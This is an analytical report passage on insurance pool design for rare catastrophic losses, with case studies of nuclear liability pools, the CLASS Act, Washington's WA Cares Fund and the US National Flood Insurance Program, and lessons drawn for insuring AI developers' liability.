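Most insurers review their premiums regularly, but a few good years provide little evidence about rare losses. *An Actuarial Note on Experience Rating Nuclear Property Insurance* reports the results of the pools that insured damage to the nuclear plants themselves. By the end of 1971, they had earned about $47 million in premiums over 13 years and made a substantial profit, with losses and claims costs of nearly $15 million. But many of their policies had combined limits of $100 million, so a single accident could have cost them more than twice all the premiums they had earned.

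A committee of these insurers decided to give past experience a weight of

P ÷ (P + K)

where P is the premiums earned over 20 years and K is $500 million. With $47 million of premiums, the weight is 9%. If losses had been half of what the insurers expected, this would have lowered the price by only about 4%. Such a low weight protects a pool from cutting its price after a lucky decade, although the choice of K is itself a judgment.

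Raising the price after a loss makes later members pay for an earlier mistake, and some may leave. Regulators may also refuse the increase. Kousky and Cooke say that state insurance commissioners in the United States tend to put low prices and the availability of cover ahead of insurers' solvency. But a large accident doesn't always cause a crisis. After the Three Mile Island reactor accident in 1979, the price of nuclear liability cover rose only modestly, according to Arceneaux and colleagues, and insurers increased the limit from $140 million to $160 million.

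A pool can also keep its price and cut its benefits. This is easier when the pool pays a benefit it defines itself, such as a daily allowance for care, than when a court sets the damages. If the $5 billion pool lowered its limit to $4 billion, its premium would fall to $400 million, but a developer that caused a $5 billion accident would still owe the other $1 billion, and its victims would lose whatever it couldn't pay. Cuts should therefore apply only to future accidents, and members need enough notice to find other cover.

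### Letting the members own the insurer

In a mutual, the policyholders own the insurer, so they receive the surplus when the price is too high and can agree to pay more when it is too low. The American factory mutuals began in 1835, when textile mill owner Zachariah Allen made his mill safer against fire and his insurer refused to lower his premium. He and other mill owners set up their own company, which returned unspent premiums to them as dividends (*The Role of Insurance in Reducing Losses from Extreme Events*, 2016).

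Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual that insures nuclear plants against property damage, can also demand extra money from its members. The insurance rating agency AM Best says NEIL can call for up to ten times each member's annual premium and can suspend payments to policyholders. Members must have an investment-grade credit rating or provide collateral. NEIL has never called for this extra money, so nobody has tested whether all its members would pay promptly.

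A right to call for ten times the premium is useful only if the premium is high enough. A developers' mutual that charged $500 million a year on the same terms could call for another $5 billion. It would need no outside investors and could return most of the premiums after a year without a loss. If it charged only $56 million, it could call for only $560 million, about a ninth of the possible loss.

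In this arrangement, the members' own finances replace the capital, so the members still bear the cost. Five equal members would each have to find $1 billion at short notice, perhaps just after an accident had damaged the whole industry's sales and share prices. If the developer that caused the accident went bankrupt and the contract required the other four to cover its share, they would each have to pay $1.25 billion. American Nuclear Insurers has no such rule, so each insurer in that pool owes only its own share, even if another defaults.

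### Limiting the period and the total

Some harms appear long after the event that caused them. An occurrence policy covers events during the policy period no matter when the victim claims, so the insurer can face claims long after the policy ends. Trout gives asbestos as the best-known example, in which exposures in the 1950s and 1960s led to very costly lawsuits decades later. A claims-made policy covers only claims made during the policy period, so the insurer learns the cost sooner and can correct its price.

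Suppose a developer releases a model in 2027 and victims of a hidden flaw sue in 2031. Under an occurrence policy, the 2027 insurer pays, even though it set its price before anyone knew about the flaw. Under claims-made policies, the 2031 insurer pays, if the developer is still insured. An insurer that hears about the flaw in 2030 could exclude it or refuse to renew. Claims-made cover therefore makes the pool's costs easier to predict, but it could leave victims with nothing if the developer has failed or lost its insurance.

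Nuclear liability policies compromise by covering harm that happens while the policy is in force, but only if victims claim within ten years of its end, according to Arceneaux and colleagues. When Butler wrote in the late 1950s, victims had only two years. For AI, several years would be a reasonable starting point because a flaw in a model might stay hidden for some time, but there is no claims record on which to base an exact number.

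A total payout limit also protects a pool against many claims that are each within the limit for a single accident. American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance* describes a maximum of $500 million per site over the whole life of a policy. Another $500 million covers radiation claims by contractors' workers at all the insured plants combined. Claims payments and claims-handling costs both reduce a site's limit. The insurers can choose to restore it, and Arceneaux and colleagues say they generally have.

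Including legal costs in the coverage limit was unusual when the pools began. Butler explains that radiation cases could take decades and be very expensive to argue, and that the insurers had no idea how much would go to victims and how much to handling claims. They put both under one limit so that they could not owe more than they had. If an AI pool did the same, a developer that fought thousands of claims could spend much of the victims' money on lawyers. A separate limit for legal costs would avoid this, and the pool would still know the most it could owe.

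The nuclear pools also insured the companies that supplied the plants, but would not pay more than their total capacity for an accident at any one plant. Claims against the plant's operator and other suppliers could use up that capacity, so a supplier with a valid policy could be left without cover. Butler conceded that this might look inequitable, but he saw no other way to keep the pools from promising more than they could pay. AI developers and their suppliers should know about any such rule before they rely on a pool.

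### Signs that the price is too low

Insurers often judge a price by its loss ratio, which is claims divided by premiums. Trout gives 40% to 60% as a typical target. A ratio above 90% suggests underpricing or unexpectedly high claims, and one below 40% suggests overpricing.

These benchmarks work for frequent claims but can be badly misleading for rare ones. With the correct premium of $500 million, the $5 billion pool has a loss ratio of 0% in 99 years out of 100 and 1,000% in the remaining year. The nuclear property insurers' loss ratio up to 1971 was about 32%, which suggests overpricing by this standard, but one more loss of $100 million would have raised it to about 245%.

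A catastrophe pool needs warning signs that appear before a large loss:

- The premium is less than the cost of capital. In the $5 billion example, members would have to pay about $444 million a year even if the expected loss were zero. A lower price may be right if the capital also backs other business, but otherwise someone is providing it cheaply or it isn't there.
- The pool's money, together with what it can reliably call for, is less than the most it could owe.
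- Reinsurers refuse to take part of the risk, or want more for it than the pool charges its members.
- The price falls because of competition or political pressure, without new evidence that the risk has fallen. Trout warns that this could happen if the law required developers to buy insurance but let financially weak insurers provide it.
- Estimates of what old claims will cost keep rising. Trout notes a suggestion that underwriters may underprice slow-emerging risks because their successors will have to deal with the claims.
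- The pool cuts its price or pays refunds mainly because there has been no large accident.
- The pool borrows to pay ordinary claims, or its premiums no longer cover the interest on its debt.

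## Voluntary or compulsory membership: two long-term care schemes

The right premium depends on who joins, and the managers of a voluntary pool have to set it before they know who will. Trout would avoid this problem for AI developers by making insurance compulsory. The United States has tried both approaches for long-term care, which means help with everyday tasks such as washing, dressing and eating. The federal CLASS Act of 2010 created a voluntary scheme, which the government abandoned before anyone had enrolled. Washington State's WA Cares Fund requires most workers to contribute and began paying benefits in July 2026.

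Long-term care looks like a good candidate for pooling because most people need some and a few need a great deal. *Report on the Actuarial, Marketing, and Legal Analyses of the CLASS Program* (2011), from the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, estimated that 65-year-olds would spend an average of $47,000 on care over their lifetimes, and that 5% of people would spend $250,000. Medicare, the federal health program for older people, doesn't cover this care. Medicaid, the program for people with little money, usually pays only after they have used up their savings. Private insurance is expensive and hard to get for people already in poor health, and only 2.8% of Americans had it in 2011.

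### What the CLASS Act promised

Congress passed the Community Living Assistance Services and Supports (CLASS) Act in March 2010 as part of the Affordable Care Act. Its main terms were:

- Workers aged 18 or over could join whatever their health, and only their age could affect the standard premium.
- Members who could no longer manage two or three of six basic activities, or who had a similar level of cognitive impairment, would receive cash for life. The benefit would average at least $50 a day and rise with inflation.
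- Members had to pay premiums for five years before claiming, and earn about $1,120 a year in at least three of those years.
- Poor workers and full-time students would pay only a token premium.
- Premiums had to pay for all benefits, without taxpayers' money, and keep the scheme solvent for 75 years.
- Administration could take no more than 3% of premiums.

The first four terms made the scheme generous, and the last two left ordinary members to pay for it. The earnings rule did little to keep out people who already needed care, since $1,120 was about four weeks' full-time pay at the federal minimum wage. Token premiums also shifted costs to other members, because if one member in five pays almost nothing, the other four have to pay 25% more.

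The 3% limit on administrative spending made healthy members harder to recruit. HHS found that private long-term care insurers spent between 6% and 20% on administration. On a monthly premium of $235, the limit would have left about $7 for advertising, enrolling members, collecting premiums and processing claims. Employers that chose to take part could enroll their workers automatically, but the Congressional Budget Office and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, both said that few were likely to take part.

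### A surplus that was already owed

In April 2010 Richard Foster, the chief actuary for Medicare and Medicaid, estimated that CLASS would save the federal government $38 billion by the end of fiscal year 2019. He attributed the saving to the first five years, when members would pay premiums but nobody could claim. He expected spending to exceed premiums later, and saw "a very serious risk" that adverse selection would make the scheme unsustainable.

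A hypothetical scheme shows how both statements can be true. One million members pay $100 a month, or $1.2 billion a year. Claims begin in year 6 at $300 million and grow by $300 million a year as more members become disabled. Over ten years the scheme collects $12 billion and pays out $4.5 billion, so a ten-year budget shows a surplus of $7.5 billion. But claims exceed premiums in year 10, and if the fund earns no interest, it runs out in year 16.

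A ten-year budget counts the early premiums as a gain but leaves out most of the claims they are meant to pay. The 75-year solvency rule was a much better test, and it gave officials a legal reason to stop a scheme that looked profitable over ten years.

### What the cover would have cost

Long-term care insurers had claims records, but only for customers who had passed a health check or joined through a large employer. HHS therefore commissioned two models, one from Actuarial Research Corporation (ARC) and one from Avalere Health, that drew on national disability surveys. Officials used the models to price several versions of the scheme, assuming in most cases that 2% of eligible workers would join.

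| Plan | Main changes from the most natural reading of the law | Average monthly premium | View of HHS's lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | $235–391 | Lawful |
| Modified | Members earn at least $12,000 in each of the first five years; premiums rise 2.8% a year; no token premiums | $114–160 | Arguable, but open to challenge |
| Enhanced | As Modified, but benefits fall by 80% after five years of claims, and workers at large employers join first | $99–106 | Unlawful, because the scheme might never open to everyone |
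| Family of Options | Members choose between Modified and a three-year benefit that grows the longer they go without claiming | $112–148 | No legal authority |

The rules on who could join and how premiums rose affected the estimated premium more than the choice of model did. In August 2010, ARC's model estimated an average premium of $354 under the law's rules, and $134 with stricter work and earnings rules and rising premiums. Requiring earnings of $12,000 a year for five years would exclude many people who were already too ill to work much.

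However, the price is lower partly because some of the payment is postponed. A premium of $114 that rises by 2.8% a year reaches about $227 after 25 years, while the Basic plan's premium would normally stay the same for as long as a member kept paying.

The firms also modeled adverse selection differently. In one of its methods, ARC assumed that everyone already disabled enough to qualify would join in the first year, keep working through the five-year wait and claim as soon as possible. Avalere made a similar but weaker assumption, since selection is unlikely to be that perfect. The firms also used different surveys to measure disability. Outside experts who reviewed the models in June 2011 found the methods credible and the estimates plausible, although they debated whether ARC's disability rates were too high. They also said there was no definitive way to predict who would join.

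HHS considered other ways to discourage people from joining just before they needed care. One plan would have paid nothing for the first 15 years if a disability was caused by a serious condition the member had when joining. Another would have paid only $5 or $10 a day for perhaps the first 20 years. HHS did not model either plan and doubted that healthy workers would want them.

#### The $3,000 premium

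HHS's *Memorandum on the Report on the CLASS Program* says that the Basic plan might cost $3,000 a month if adverse selection were "particularly serious". Accounts of CLASS often repeat this figure.

The $3,000 figure has a narrower meaning in the full report. The scheme's chief actuary calculated it for a "pre-paid" plan in which every member would eventually claim, so members would be saving for their own care. Five years of monthly payments at $3,000 come to $180,000, enough for almost ten years of benefits at $50 a day, ignoring interest and inflation. HHS presented the figure as the top of the possible range and said that nobody could sell such a plan.

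### How a premium spiral works

The price can rise toward that limit without anyone's health getting worse. In an invented example, a pool has 5,000 workers in five equal groups, with expected costs of $40, $60, $90, $140 and $270 a month per worker. Its administrators can't ask about health, so they charge everyone the average cost of the pool's members. Workers know roughly how likely they are to need care and will pay up to 1.4 times their expected cost.

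| Year | Groups in the pool, by expected monthly cost | Monthly price | Groups that leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40, $60, $90, $140, $270 | $120 | $40 and $60 |
| 2 | $90, $140, $270 | $167 | $90 |
| 3 | $140, $270 | $205 | $140 |
| 4 | $270 | $270 | None |

Each departure raises the average cost of those who remain, so by year 4 the price has more than doubled and four-fifths of the members have left.

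A spiral can also stop partway. If workers would pay 1.5 times their expected cost instead of 1.4, the $140 group would accept a price of up to $210 and stay in year 3. The pool would then settle at $205 with 2,000 members. The designers could predict the outcome only if they knew quite precisely how much people dislike risk. HHS had commissioned a survey on what people would pay for different plans, but it was unfinished when the department made its decision.

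Compulsory membership stops the spiral in year 1, with the premium at $120 a month, but it doesn't reduce the total cost of care. The $40 group pays $80 a month more than its expected cost, and the next two groups pay $60 and $30 more. This subsidizes the $140 group by $20 and the $270 group by $150. Supporters of compulsion have to defend this transfer as well as the stability that compulsion brings.

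### Why the government stopped

In October 2011, after nineteen months of work, Kathy Greenlee, the official in charge of CLASS, told the health secretary that she saw no way forward. The scheme had to be solvent and lawful, and it had to attract the assumed number of members. The Basic plan was lawful, but hardly anyone involved thought that 2% of workers would buy it. Healthy workers could get similar private cover for much less, and most private buyers preferred benefits of $150 to $200 a day for a few years to $50 a day for life. Greenlee warned that if healthy workers stayed away, the scheme would "quickly collapse".

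Changes that might have made the scheme solvent also made it harder to defend in court. HHS's lawyers doubted, for example, that the power to make "exceptions" to the minimum earnings rule extended to raising the minimum tenfold. Greenlee noted that every such change added to the legal risk, and that the scheme would probably end if a court struck one down.

The law also had no provision for what would happen to members if the scheme closed. By then, some would have paid for years and become too ill to buy private insurance. A pool that opens and then fails can leave its members worse off than if it had never existed, which is a good reason to stop before enrollment even when the forecasts are uncertain.

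HHS chose cautious assumptions that tended to produce high premiums, so it did not prove that every voluntary scheme would fail. The Modified plan's prices were low enough that 2% membership was at least plausible. But HHS could not show that any lawful version would stay solvent for 75 years. Congress repealed the act in January 2013.

### Washington's compulsory fund

Washington's legislature created WA Cares in 2019. The program also accepts people regardless of their health, but members cannot leave if they find the price too high, and the promised benefits are much smaller.

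| | CLASS, Basic plan | WA Cares |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Voluntary | Compulsory for most employees |
| Price | $235–391 a month (estimate) | 0.58% of wages, or about $24 a month on $50,000 a year |
| Benefit | At least $50 a day on average, for life | Up to $36,500 in total, rising with inflation |
| Contributions needed for the full benefit | Five years | Ten years, or three of the last six |
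| Care needed to qualify | Help with two or three basic activities | Help with three basic activities for at least 90 days |

According to Spokane Public Radio's *Nation's first state-run long-term care insurance program about to launch in WA* (2026), about 3.7 million workers contribute to the program. Contributions began in July 2023 and stop when a person retires or leaves the workforce. A year counts only if the person worked at least 500 hours. People born before 1968 who will retire too soon to earn the full benefit get a tenth of it for each year they contribute.

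Benefits began on 1 July 2026 for people living in Washington, and those who have moved away can claim from July 2030. By 22 June, 113 people had applied and the state had found 44 of them eligible. Officials expect 25,000 people to use the benefit in the first year. The early count is weak evidence for or against that forecast, because it covers less than two months of applications, all made before benefits were available.

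Compulsory membership explains only part of the price difference between the two schemes, because WA Cares also caps its benefit. At $50 a day, the WA Cares maximum of $36,500 lasts two years, whereas a CLASS member could have claimed for decades. A cap would have made CLASS cheaper too, and it would have attracted fewer people who expected to need care for many years. Compulsory membership and the cap both helped WA Cares, but we can't tell from these two cases how much each contributed.

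### How exemptions let selection back in

WA Cares was never fully compulsory, because the legislature let employees opt out if they had bought private long-term care insurance before November 2021. Washington Research Council's *Some good news on long-term care program solvency* reports that the people who opted out earned more on average than those who stayed, which raised the premium rate the fund needed.

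Workers may have left for reasons unrelated to their health. Contributions are a share of wages, but the maximum benefit is the same for everyone. A worker on $150,000 pays $870 a year and one on $50,000 pays $290 for the same cover. High earners therefore had the most to gain from leaving, and the fund lost three times as much revenue when a worker on $150,000 left as when one on $50,000 did.

Several groups can still choose whether to take part. Giese, Gunnlaugsson and Pollock (2024), in *WA Cares Fund Actuarial Valuation as of June 30, 2024*, list the self-employed, temporary workers on certain visas, some disabled veterans, the spouses of people on active military duty, employees who live in another state, tribes, and people who move away and want to keep their cover. The three, from the actuarial firm Milliman, estimated whether the fund could pay its costs over the next 75 years. In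 their base scenario, in present values, the calculation is

$130.4 billion of premiums + $1.3 billion already in the fund − $118.6 billion of claims − $8.7 billion of expenses = $4.4 billion

The surplus equals 3.5% of expected claims. If the voluntary groups are much costlier than assumed, it becomes a shortfall of $11.9 billion, and if they are much cheaper, it grows to $26.4 billion. The gap between these two outcomes, about $38 billion, is nearly a third of all expected claims, even though most workers have no choice about joining. Giese and colleagues regard all of these outcomes as equally likely, so the small surplus in the base scenario is not a best guess.

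### What compulsion did and did not fix

Compulsory membership gave the state time to correct mistakes in WA Cares. Greenlee feared that CLASS, a voluntary scheme, could collapse quickly because a price rise would drive away the members it needed most. In the high-selection scenario for WA Cares, the fund lasts until 2078, and benefits must then fall by 25%. In the worst of the Milliman team's other tests, the fund runs out in 2054 and benefits fall by 46%. These would be serious failures, but the state would have decades to anticipate them.

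The state also saves on recruiting members, but expected expenses are still about 6.7% of premiums, more than twice the 3% that CLASS would have allowed. If a scheme that collects its premiums through payrolls can't keep costs under 3%, a voluntary one that had to advertise had little chance of doing so.

Compulsory membership did not make the long-range estimates more accurate. The Washington Research Council describes a 2020 study that put the necessary contribution at 0.66% of wages, above the legal maximum of 0.58%. A 2022 study found 0.58% to be enough, partly because it assumed higher investment returns. The Office of the State Actuary's *Actuarial Valuation of the WA Cares Fund* (2025) assumes returns of 4.0% to 4.4% a year and calculates that the base scenario's surplus would disappear if they averaged about 3.5% or less.

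The same office, which reviews the fund's finances for the state, recommended keeping the rate at 0.58% until the fund has paid benefits for several years. Waiting for evidence is reasonable, but 0.58% is already the legal maximum. If costs are higher than expected, the council that sets the rate can't raise it, so the legislature would have to raise the limit, reduce benefits or find other money.

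By the three tests for a public pool, WA Cares is affordable for most workers and probably self-sustaining for several decades, but it is harder to call sound, because it has a small margin for a 75-year promise and no automatic way to raise its premium. It does this well on the tests partly because it leaves much of the risk uninsured. The average nursing home cost about $6,500 a month in 2011, so even at those prices the $36,500 benefit would cover less than six months. The benefit helps people who need a little care at home, but it does little for the 5% whose care costs $250,000.

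### The case for and against making people join

Supporters of compulsion say a broad membership makes cover cheaper for those who need it. Jennifer Ferguson, a deputy director of WA Cares, argued that covering all workers keeps contributions low, and that people pay while they are earning and stop when they retire (The Center Square's *Long-term WA Cares benefits now available, but few residents eligible*). Another argument for compulsion is that taxpayers, through Medicaid, pay for the care of people who go without insurance and run out of money.

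Elizabeth New of the Washington Policy Center, a think tank, calls the contribution a "worker penalty". She objects that about three people in ten will never need long-term care, and that low-paid workers help to pay for people who could afford their own. The first objection applies to all insurance, since most homeowners never have a fire. The second is stronger because, although low earners pay less than high earners for the same benefit, they are more likely to qualify for Medicaid in old age and so gain less from WA Cares.

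Republicans in the state House raised a different concern, that the benefit may give people a "false sense of security", according to KIRO 7's *WA Cares program to begin paying long-term care benefits*. If they are right, some workers will save less or skip private insurance because they think the state will cover their care. Nobody has yet measured whether this happens.

Compulsion also removes the warning a voluntary pool gets when members leave because it offers poor value. Members of a compulsory pool can only complain to politicians or vote. Washington's legislature passed the scheme over Republican objections, then delayed it by 18 months and changed it several times, including by letting people who leave the state keep their cover. Some of these changes made the scheme fairer, but the ones that added benefits or let people opt out cost the fund money.

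In 2024 opponents put Initiative 2124, which would have made WA Cares optional, to a statewide vote, but it failed (New, *WA Cares commission meets, hears financial updates*). Passing it could have been nearly as damaging as repeal. High earners and healthy workers who did not expect to need care would have had the most reason to leave, and the fund could not have raised its rate above 0.58% to make up for the lost contributions.

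## Keeping prices tied to risk: the US flood programme

We don't yet know how decades of political pressure will affect the price of WA Cares, but the National Flood Insurance Program has faced such pressure for more than half a century. Congress created the program in 1968, millions of households joined, and until 2005 it mostly covered its own costs. It now owes the Treasury $22.5 billion and has no realistic prospect of repaying it.

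### What Congress wanted

Homeowners' insurance in the United States doesn't cover floods. In the 1950s, private insurers knew too little about flood risk to price it accurately, and many people couldn't have afforded the premiums for such a catastrophic risk, according to *Flood Insurance* (2023), a review by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

Congress passed the 1968 law to spend less on repairing flooded homes, find out where floods were likely, offer insurance at reasonable prices and discourage careless building on floodplains. People can buy cover only if their community enforces rules on land use and construction in high-risk zones, where the chance of a flood is at least 1% a year. Since 1973, owners in those zones with federally backed mortgages have generally had to buy flood cover. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs the programme.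 Private companies sell most of the policies and keep about 30% of the premium, but they bear none of the risk.

### How prices drifted from risk

The largest departure from sound pricing was deliberate. Buildings that were already standing when FEMA first mapped an area's flood risk got a discount, because their owners had built without knowing the danger. If a new map later moved a building into a riskier zone, the owner could keep the old zone's price. FEMA generally didn't ask for the elevation of the older buildings, so it couldn't calculate how much revenue it was giving up.

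The standard prices were also crude. They depended mainly on the flood zone and on a building's height relative to the expected flood, and the same rates applied across the country. Cover of $250,000, the most the programme sells for a house, cost the same for a $250,000 home as for a $5 million one. A shallow flood can easily do $250,000 of damage to the expensive home, but only a rare, severe flood would do that much damage to the cheaper one. The old method therefore tended to overcharge owners of cheaper homes and undercharge owners of expensive ones.

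FEMA's maps made this worse. According to the Associated Press' *Millions who need flood insurance the most don’t have it*, the maps are often out of date and leave out some kinds of flooding, such as inland flooding from heavy rain. When floods hit eastern Kentucky in July 2022, only 18% of the buildings struck were in a mapped high-risk zone, and only 2.1% of properties in the area had flood insurance. The maps no longer set prices, but they still determine who has to buy flood insurance.

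FEMA also aimed for total premiums to cover an average year in its own claims history. Suppose ordinary years cost $1 billion and one year in 40 costs $20 billion. The true average is about $1.5 billion a year. But there is a 40% chance that 36 years will pass without a catastrophe, and a programme that set premiums from that record would charge about a third less than it needed. GAO found that FEMA's old method did not reflect the risk of catastrophic floods.

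A small share of properties accounts for a large share of the programme's claims costs because some properties flood repeatedly. GAO reports that, by December 2021, 48% of all claims money had gone to properties with two or more losses. It also reports that about 2.5% of policies cover properties with repeated losses whose owners have not reduced the risk, for example by raising the building. The 48% also includes claims on properties that owners have since made safer or stopped insuring, so it cannot all be attributed to that 2.5% of policies.

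### The debt

The 1968 law let the program borrow from the Treasury after extreme floods instead of saving for them. Its debt never exceeded $1 billion before 2005, and the program had repaid it all by 2003, with some help from Congress in the early 1980s. The later record comes from the Congressional Research Service's *National Flood Insurance Program Borrowing Authority* (2026). Federal fiscal years start in October, so the loans for Hurricane Katrina, which struck in August 2005, appear mostly under fiscal year 2006.

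| Fiscal year | Borrowed | Main reason | Debt at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | $16.6 billion | Hurricanes Katrina, Rita and Wilma | $16.9 billion |
| 2013 | $6.25 billion | Hurricane Sandy | $24.0 billion |
| 2017 | $7.4 billion | Earlier floods, then Hurricane Harvey | $30.4 billion |
| 2018 | $6.1 billion | Hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria | $20.5 billion |
| 2025 | $2.0 billion | Flood claims | $22.5 billion |

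The debt fell in 2018 only because Congress cancelled $16 billion of it. The programme had reached its legal borrowing limit on 22 September 2017, with hurricane claims still to pay. Congress cancelled that amount on 26 October, and two weeks later the programme borrowed again.

Since 2005 the programme has paid $6.17 billion in interest but only $2.82 billion in principal, and it has repaid no principal since 2014. FEMA puts the interest at about $619 million a year, or roughly $138 per policy. That estimate seems to date from 2023, before the latest $2 billion loan, so the current interest cost is probably somewhat higher.

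GAO attributes the debt largely to the discounts. Without them, the programme could have built up a surplus before 2005 and used it to pay for some of the later storms. On this view, FEMA incurred the cost each time it sold a policy too cheaply, and Katrina only revealed it. The argument is convincing, but nobody knows how much of the debt came from the discounts. FEMA couldn't calculate the discounts' value at the time, and even a correctly priced programme would have had to borrow if its worst years came early.

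### Raising prices and retreating

Congress tried to correct the prices in 2012. The Biggert-Waters Act began to withdraw discounts and required a reserve fund for catastrophes. Homeowners protested, and in 2014 the Homeowner Flood Insurance Affordability Act canceled or slowed many of the increases. To help pay for the remaining discounts, it added a yearly charge of $25 for main homes and $250 for other properties.

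Even Representative Maxine Waters, a sponsor whose name the first law carries, supported changing it. In 2014 she asked GAO to review FEMA's rates. Her office later said that Congress was at the time addressing "the unintended consequences of premium increases" (InsuranceNewsNet's *Waters Responds to Flood Insurance Rate-Setting Report* (2016)). The politics favored a retreat because a household facing a large increase knows exactly what it would lose, while taxpayers see the cost of a discount only after a disaster, when the program borrows.

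### Risk Rating 2.0

FEMA then changed the method of setting prices. It introduced Risk Rating 2.0 for new policies in October 2021 and for renewals from April 2022. The method has three main steps:

1. FEMA runs groups of typical homes through several catastrophe models, which simulate many possible floods, and calculates the average yearly loss. The models include heavy rain, coastal erosion and tsunamis as well as rivers and storm surges.
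2. It adds expenses, the net cost of reinsurance and a charge for the risk it keeps. The result is the total premium the program needs.
3. It divides that total among policyholders according to each building's location, elevation, construction and rebuilding cost, and the cover they choose.

FEMA also adjusted the modeled losses after comparing them with its own claims from 1992 to 2018. Because the new prices use modeled losses, they can account for a catastrophe that isn't yet in the record, although a model can still underestimate the risk.

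The old method had suggested that 22% of policies were underpriced, but under the new one, 66% were underpriced in December 2022. The median household was paying $689 a year, including fees, and needed to pay $1,288. Prices for about 9% of policies needed to at least quadruple. Prices fell immediately for about 19% of policyholders, many of whom had cheaper homes.

Critics dispute the method as well as the cost. Ten states sued FEMA over the method in June 2023, though it was still in force three years later. Representative Troy Carter of Louisiana said FEMA had "many alternative ways" to calculate the risk, according to The Advocate's *Louisiana lawmakers pan GAO report on FEMA flood insurance pricing*. GAO found that the method generally followed actuarial standards and was a substantial improvement. That is a strong reason not to return to the old method, though it doesn't show that every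 individual price is right.

### Limits on yearly increases

By law, FEMA can't raise most premiums by more than 18% a year. The limit is 25% for some second homes, businesses and properties with severe repeated losses, and between 5% and 15% for certain others. In GAO's example, a household pays $1,017 for a policy whose full price is $2,200. The first increase raises the premium to $1,200. If the full price stayed the same, the household would reach it at the fifth increase. A policy whose premium had to quadruple would need nine increases.

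GAO estimated how long the change would take across the whole programme and how much premium FEMA would fail to collect in the meantime.

| Limit on yearly increases | Years until 95% of policies pay the full price | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 34 | $69 billion |
| Current limits (18% for most policies) | 15 | $26.7 billion |
| 25% | 11 | $18 billion |

Members of Congress have proposed the 9% limit. GAO assumed that everyone would renew. If 6% of the policyholders with underpriced policies left each year, the shortfall under current limits would fall to about $19 billion.

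Meanwhile, some policyholders pay too much. The full price already includes a charge for catastrophes, yet policyholders also pay an 18% reserve fund assessment and the flat charge from 2014. Residents of some communities get 5% to 45% off because their local government takes part in a flood safety scheme, and other policyholders in the same state largely pay for these discounts. GAO counted 19 activities that earn a discount, but only four of them reduce potential damage to buildings the programme already insures.

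### Fewer members at higher prices

By September 2026 the typical policy cost about $1,100 a year, roughly 90% more than five years earlier, according to the Associated Press. Over the same period, the number of policies fell by about 500,000, to 4.5 million. In Texas the number fell 7% in one year, according to CBS News' *As risk rises, costly coverage causes thousands of Texans drop flood insurance*.

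Prices explain only part of the decline. The programme lost about 60,000 policies a year between the start of 2019 and October 2021, before the new method began, and about 140,000 a year over the next fifteen months. But premiums had been rising before 2021 too, and some customers may have switched to private insurers, which had 641,000 flood policies in 2022, up from 372,000 in 2018.

A group of senators wants FEMA to halt the new method. They argue in a letter, published in Magnolia Tribune's *Mississippi Senators want FEMA to halt implementation of Biden-era NFIP Risk Rating* (2026), that when households leave the program, the risk becomes more concentrated and premiums rise further. That applies to a pool with a uniform price, as in the long-term care example. When each household pays for its own risk, one household's departure affects its neighbors' premiums much less, and if that household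 was underpaying, the program loses less money. The senators' other argument, that people without insurance are more likely to need federal disaster aid, is stronger.

### The program in late 2026

Congress has not passed a lasting reform since 2014. Instead, it has extended the programme 36 times since September 2017, usually for a few months (Hemenway, 2026, *National Flood Insurance Program's Authority to Expire in December*). The programme lapsed for 43 days during a government shutdown in October and November 2025. FEMA could not sell or renew policies, and its borrowing limit dropped from more than $30 billion to $1 billion.

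The flood program's latest extension runs through 11 December 2026 (NAHB's *National Flood Insurance Program Extended Through Dec. 11* (2026)) and came in a stopgap law that also funds other federal programs. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported that, as of 30 November, another stopgap looked inevitable and the White House had suggested funding the government until 31 March. Congress will probably extend the flood program for another few months in the same way.

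The program has limited money to pay claims. It had $4.8 billion available in October 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Brief Introduction to the National Flood Insurance Program* (2024). By September 2025 it had only $1.7 billion, despite borrowing $2 billion in between. About $1.1 billion of the remaining money was in the reserve fund, which the law requires to hold 1% of the value insured, or about $13 billion. In March 2026 the program could still borrow $7.9 billion. Together, the $1.7 billion and the borrowing capacity come to about $9.6 billion, enough for one storm like Harvey, which cost the program more than $9 billion, but not for another season like 2005. The program is not self-sustaining or financially sound, and it is becoming less affordable.

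### Failed insurance or something else?

The programme has failed as insurance. It charged too little for decades, did not know how much its discounts cost, and needed $16 billion of debt relief. It insures only 2.4% of properties, although 8.4% face severe or extreme flood risk.

The program's defenders can answer that it exists partly to replace disaster aid and to control building on floodplains, and that Congress never intended it as ordinary insurance. More than 22,000 communities have accepted its rules. Charging full prices in 1968 would have kept out many of the people it was meant to reach. A review for the Trump administration said in May 2026 that the program's goals "often pull in opposite directions", so progress on one may mean failing at another.

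This defense explains why there was a subsidy, but not the form it took. Congress based the discounts on a building's age rather than its owner's income, which is a poor way to run a relief program. The saving on disaster aid is also smaller than it might seem. After the 2022 floods in Kentucky, FEMA's direct aid came to nearly $90 million, about a fifth of the lowest estimate of the cost of rebuilding. A heavily discounted policy can therefore cost taxpayers more than the aid it replaces, although it leaves the household much better off. Low premiums also work against the building rules by making it cheaper to live where floods are likely.

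### Charging full prices and helping poor households separately

Many economists would charge everyone the full price and help poorer households through a separate programme that Congress pays for openly. In 2014 Carolyn Kousky and Howard Kunreuther proposed combining a means-tested voucher with a low-interest loan to make the building safer.

GAO estimated the cost of two versions. Suppose a household has an income of $40,000, the median income in its area is $80,000, and its full premium is $900. The first version caps the household's payment at 1% of its income, so it pays $400 and the government pays $500. The second gives larger discounts to poorer households. This household gets 80% off, so it pays $180 and the government pays $720. The first version would cost between $585 million and $2 billion in its first year, depending on the income limits, and the second about $1.3 billion.

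GAO compared the cost of targeted help with $3.9 billion for the existing discounts in 2023. Its other figure, $2.7 billion, is a better comparison because it excludes the roughly 30% of any extra premium that would go to the companies that sell the policies. Targeted help still looks cheaper, but much of the saving would come from households that lost their discount and got no help in its place.

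Replacing premium discounts with income-based aid would be politically difficult. Without a transition, a family just above the income limit could see its premium quadruple in one year. House prices in risky areas might also fall, which would hurt owners whatever their income. Congress would have to approve the aid every year, whereas a discount already in law continues without a vote. Economists like the fact that the aid's cost would be visible, but that would also make it an easy target for cuts.

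The design has practical problems too:

- GAO had to estimate incomes from neighborhood medians. A real program would have to check each household's income, and private insurers told GAO they did not want to handle customers' tax documents.
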